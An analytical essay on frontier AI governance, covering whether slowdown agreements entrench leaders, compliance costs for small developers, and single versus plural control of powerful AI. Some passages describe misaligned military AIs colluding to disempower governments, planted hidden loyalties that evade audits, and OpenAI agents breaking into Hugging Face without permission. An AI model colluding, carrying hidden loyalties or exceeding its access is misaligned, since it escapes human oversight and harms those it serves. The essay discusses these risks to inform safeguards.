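Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that his plan would greatly benefit Anthropic and other established companies. Amodei may have mixed motives, but the plan's effect on competition depends more on what the companies would agree to limit.

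Suppose a leader is four months ahead of a follower, and an agreement halves everyone's pace. The gap in ability stays the same, but the follower now needs eight months to reach the leader's starting point. A cap on the growth of computing could therefore help preserve the existing ranking. A capability checkpoint could instead narrow the gap. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that has become good at hacking must pass certain safety tests before its developer can continue. The leader reaches such a checkpoint first, and if it has to wait four months, the follower catches up.

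Developers that don't join an agreement to slow down can gain on those that do. If the leader and other signatories went at half speed for a year while the follower kept its old pace, the follower would end the year two months ahead. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average, so on the same assumptions they would draw level in 14 months. In practice it would take longer, because slower American progress would leave them less to copy. Amodei wrote that regulation covering all American frontier developers would be the most effective way to slow down, because it would bind even unwilling developers. It would also be the most effective way to stop an American developer outside the agreement from overtaking the leaders.

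Outside evaluators could also make a cartel easier to sustain. Cartels often collapse because members cheat and the others can't tell. Evaluators who could verify that every developer was keeping to a slowdown would make the agreement more credible, but they would also make this kind of collapse less likely. Evaluators alone don't restrict competition, since one developer can admit them without agreeing anything with the others, as Anthropic has done. They may not be independent, however. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, which is a large contract for an evaluator to put at risk.

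### Can small firms afford the rules?

Safety rules can keep out competitors even if nobody intends them to, because a large developer can spread the cost over more customers. Anthropic has proposed rules that would require developers of powerful models to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Developers would also have to hire an independent evaluator, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop them from choosing the most lenient one. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes these duties in more detail.

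If the rules cost each developer $20 million a year, fixed costs would rise by only 2% for a developer that spends $1 billion a year on training. The rules would therefore hardly change how many developers could afford to stay at the frontier. But they would triple the fixed costs of a specialist that spends $10 million a year on training. In the standard model of competition described earlier, a market that supported ten such specialists would then have room for only five or six.

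Exempting small developers would avoid most of this, and Lawfare reports that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should spare companies that are not at the frontier. But the exemption may not last. Anthropic proposes eventually basing the rules on what a model can do, because dangerous models will need less computation over time. By some estimates, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $8 million in two years. A model dangerous enough to need the rules today would be just as dangerous when a small company could afford to build it. The government would then have to keep the company out, leave a dangerous model unchecked, or pay for the testing itself.

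Delays can also hurt the leaders. The median top-ranked model has held its place for about seven weeks, so a 30-day review takes up much of the lead a developer might expect. If only the most capable models have to wait, developers just behind them gain a month. The same review would hurt smaller companies if customers or government agencies started to insist on models that had passed it and those companies could not get theirs reviewed.

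## Would spread-out power be safer, and what could keep it spread?

Rules that keep dangerous AI models away from small companies leave those models with a few large companies and the governments that supervise them. Some people who worry about AI would go further and give the most capable systems to a single holder, which others think would be the greatest danger.

### The case for a single actor

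Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" for a world order in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level and can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world government would qualify.

A sole developer of frontier AI would have nobody to race. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, describe the problem he objected to: a company can see that it is moving too fast and still refuse to slow down because a competitor won't. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build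 AI as fast and as easily as they can. These concerns are a better argument for slowing down than for having a single developer, and Christiano's own remedies include transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

80,000 Hours lists two other possible benefits of concentrated power. Great powers could not go to war if one country held all the power, and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons if only one actor had the necessary systems.

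In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom generalises the worry about misuse by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Atomic bombs are hard to make because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Suppose instead that anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million were willing to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people, and the threat of punishment would not deter them.

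Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people and states have very varied motives. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He describes four kinds of danger:

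| Danger | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost anyone can cause mass destruction | Bombs made from household materials | Close surveillance of everyone |
| Powerful states gain by attacking | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer | An authority above states |
| Many small harms add up | Much worse global warming | An authority above states |
| A technology has a hidden fatal flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution, if nobody else rushes ahead |

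Modest limits on access do little to reduce the first danger. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If the number could be anything from one to 100,000, with each power of ten equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers would cut the risk by only about 6%, because halving covers 0.3 of a power of ten and the range covers five. Bostrom's estimate is 5 or 10%. By the same reasoning, a government that wanted to make a dangerous AI model much safer would have to cut access from millions of people to a handful, or monitor everyone who had access.

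Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a camera and microphone that AI monitors all the time. This would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. In theory, a single superpower could impose such a scheme if it were dominant enough. Governments couldn't safely wait for the danger to appear, because the system would take years to build and they might get only days or hours of warning.

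The argument depends on whether such technologies exist. Bostrom leaves this open, though he thinks nobody should be confident that they don't. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

### Would an unchallenged ruler treat people well?

A single dominant actor could be a tyrant, but optimists reply that past rulers were cruel largely because they were insecure, greedy or misinformed. Leopold II's agents in the Congo maimed and killed people to make them collect rubber. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported grain that did not exist, the state took grain based on these reports, and tens of millions starved. A ruler with capable, obedient AI could have machines collect the rubber and get an accurate estimate of the harvest. 80,000 Hours adds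 that a ruler who could never lose power would have no rational reason to censor or torture opponents. Over centuries, with nobody to fear and plenty of time to think, such a ruler might even become kinder.

History can't settle this, because no ruler has ever been completely secure. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, partly out of fanaticism and partly because they feared enemies everywhere. A bigger problem for the optimists is that a ruler has to win power before becoming secure. That struggle would favour ruthless people, and 80,000 Hours expects the prospect of total power to make the contenders take greater risks. People also behave well partly because they need one another's help and approval. A ruler who needed nobody would lose that restraint, and could order the AI to stop criticising him.

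Even a kind ruler would leave everyone else dependent on his goodwill. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, since the master could change his mind at any time.

### The case for many actors

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, thinks nobody, including AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he credits the success of the United States over 250 years to its checks and balances, since not all its presidents have been good or brilliant. He accepts that AI is dangerous, but points out that governments have often used real dangers to take away freedoms. For example, Soviet spies did operate in the United States during the McCarthy period, but he thinks the threat did not justify the loss of liberty.

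Spread-out power also makes mistakes easier to correct. 80,000 Hours asks what would have happened if the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Bostrom also warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because a regime with a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. Many actors can also try different ways of life, which matters even if nobody is mistaken, because people want different things.

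A new idea has more chances when many people can approve it. Portugal's king turned Columbus down, but Spain's monarchs later paid for his voyage. Suppose ten independent actors each have a 20% chance of approving a good project. At least one of them will approve it 89% of the time, compared with 20% for a single actor. The same arithmetic applies to reckless projects. If each actor has only a 5% chance of approving one, it still goes ahead 40% of the time. Columbus's voyage was itself a catastrophe for the people already living in the Americas. Spreading power is therefore most valuable where people can notice and undo a mistake, and most dangerous where one mistake could be fatal.

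### Can many holders of powerful AI stay at peace?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. Bostrom notes that many nuclear strategists think this peace became reasonably stable only in the mid-1960s, when both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise attack. Before then, American war planners were much more inclined towards striking first in a crisis. If AI keeps producing new weapons, states could repeatedly go through dangerous periods like the one before the mid-1960s.

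Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects every country's armed forces to end up relying on AI for protection against everyone else's AI-run forces, which she calls extremely precarious. Developers would probably train these systems in similar ways, so the systems might share the same faults. If the American and Chinese military systems were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments. In that case, splitting powerful AI between two countries would not have kept either government in control.

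Peace also becomes harder to keep as the number of holders grows. Two holders form one pair that could fight, nine form 36, and 100 form 4,950. The victim of a cyberattack or engineered disease might not know which of the 100 to retaliate against.

The technologist Ramez Naam (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that wide access lets defenders secure their own systems and that rival developers could use their models to check one another's. He says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Cotra agrees that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, so they disagree largely about whether defence can keep up with attacks. Defence has a better chance in software, where a company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, than against a new disease, where making and distributing a vaccine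 takes months.

Peace among those who hold power would not be enough to protect everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace leaders who insist on keeping people involved, so ordinary people could lose their power even if power stayed spread among states.

The two sides are less opposed than they seem, because the number of actors who can use a technology may differ from the number who must agree to its use. Two officers must act together to launch an American land-based nuclear missile, but the president alone can give the order. An AI project could instead divide the authority to give orders. For example, five governments could jointly own the only project that builds the most dangerous systems, with any two of them able to stop it. There would be no race, few people could misuse the systems, and no single government would control them. The main weakness is that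 the country hosting the computers could seize them. The governments would also have to trust one another enough to set the project up, as the United States and the Soviet Union failed to do over atomic energy in 1946.

### What could keep power spread?

Work on this problem has only just begun. In 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on it and one public grant programme, worth $4 million. These are the main proposals:

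| Proposal | What it would weaken | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access to the best models | A developer's advantage over everyone else | Developers, and governments that restrict models |
| Open weights | A developer's power to cut off users | One capable developer, unless governments forbid it |
| Data centres in more countries | One country's control of computing | Host countries, cloud companies and the United States, which controls chip exports |
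| Audits for hidden loyalties | A leader's ability to plant systems that secretly serve him | Developers, who would have to let auditors in |
| AI trained to obey the law | A ruler's ability to replace people who would refuse illegal orders | Developers and their government customers |
| Transparency and whistleblower protection | Secrecy about what developers have and how they use it | Legislatures, or the developers themselves |
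| Sharing of gains | The dependence of people without jobs on those who own AI | Legislatures and owners |

80,000 Hours recommends sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe and otherwise giving them to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. In August 2025 Anthropic offered its models to all three branches of the US government for $1. The General Services Administration, an executive-branch agency, had arranged the deal and cancelled it for all three branches during the government's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. A legislature can't rely on AI to help it check a president if the president's officials can take that AI away.

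Nobody can take back an open-weight model once it is released, which is both a strength and a danger. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. That version still did worse than the company's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "high" level of danger. This was reassuring, but a later model could fail the same test. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by several months, so they would be a weak check on a developer whose research had suddenly accelerated. Small companies and critics of the government also still need chips to run them.

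More countries are building large data centres. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. That May, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. A host country gains some leverage because it can send police to the building, but it still depends on other countries for new chips and perhaps for the models too. 80,000 Hours recommends building data centres in democracies outside the United States. Abu Dhabi has a hereditary ruler, so a data centre there spreads power among states but not within the host state.

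Audits for hidden loyalties have had mixed results. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who tested small models only from the outside rarely detected a planted loyalty, even when they knew whom the model served. Checking the training data worked better. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams uncovered a model's hidden aim, and the fourth was the only one without access to the model's internals and training data. Auditors therefore need much deeper access than ordinary customers. Developers guard that access closely, partly because a dishonest auditor could steal the model or tamper with it.

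AI that obeyed the law could refuse illegal orders, as soldiers and officials sometimes do now. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its models tells them not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. Writing such a rule does not ensure that a model will follow it, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had no permission to do so. A ruler could also change the law before giving the orders. In March 1933 the German parliament let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, and an AI that obeyed every statute would then have enforced the cabinet's decrees. Designers would have to decide which courts and constitutional limits the AI should respect, and in which country.

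Transparency is useful only if outsiders learn about a problem in time. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. But it covers only staff whose job is to manage serious safety incidents, and it defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage. An engineer who discovered that executives were training a model to favour their own interests might have no protection. Whistleblowing will also become less effective as automated research leaves fewer people to notice problems.

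Sharing the gains from AI can spread wealth without spreading control. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received about 26% of the company and promised to spend $25 billion, partly on curing diseases. The foundation also appoints the company's board, so a few people still make the main decisions. The US government is putting $1,000 in an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 7% a year this would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, which is far too little to live on. Larger holdings would give people more independence than yearly payments, because a government would have to confiscate property to cut them off, but they would still depend on the courts to protect that property.

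### When weakening one actor strengthens another

Most of these proposals take power from someone, and it may end up with someone worse. 80,000 Hours gives the example of government oversight, which makes it harder for a company's leaders to seize power but could make it easier for officials. Officials who can forbid a company to run its best model can use that authority to punish it for refusing to help the government.

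Government officials may be a greater danger than company leaders. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), the pseudonymous writer nonplus estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Heads of government play a part in most of this risk. The two likeliest possibilities are that an autocracy gets ahead of democratic countries in AI, and that an elected leader allies with one of the top AI companies. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because their own government could see them becoming too powerful and stop them.

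These numbers are largely gut feelings, but they illustrate the trade-off. A rule that halved the risk from companies would remove 4 percentage points, but total risk would still rise if the rule also increased the other 15 points by more than about a quarter. For the rule to lower total risk, the government would therefore have to be nearly as well restrained as the companies it regulated.

Power can also move between firms and between countries. Open-weight models weaken the leading developers but strengthen Nvidia and the cloud companies by increasing demand for chips. Export controls on China reduce the risk that China will dominate but increase the share of the world's computing power that the American government can influence. Limits on American developers alone would help Chinese ones.

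Auditors who can publish findings but can't give orders can check powerful actors without gaining much power that anyone could abuse, and 80,000 Hours considers transparency and audits relatively hard for power-seekers to misuse. Lawmakers can also divide the power to give orders, for example by requiring a judge's approval before the government can make a developer change its model. James Madison wrote in 1788 that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", but that works only while the ambitious remain rivals. If the president and the leading AI company became allies, they would no longer check each other, and legislators, judges and competing developers would need capable AI that neither ally could switch off.

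Warning people about a takeover can also backfire. Anyone who believes rivals are about to seize power has a reason to seize it first, and detailed descriptions of how to do so may inspire attempts. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", and thinks work on safeguards is harder to misuse than detailed accounts of the threat.

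Safeguards are easiest to agree on while nobody knows who will win. The lead in AI has often passed between companies, so each developer has good reason to want limits on the eventual winner in case it loses. A developer that had just automated its research and could see its lead growing would have much less reason to accept those limits.
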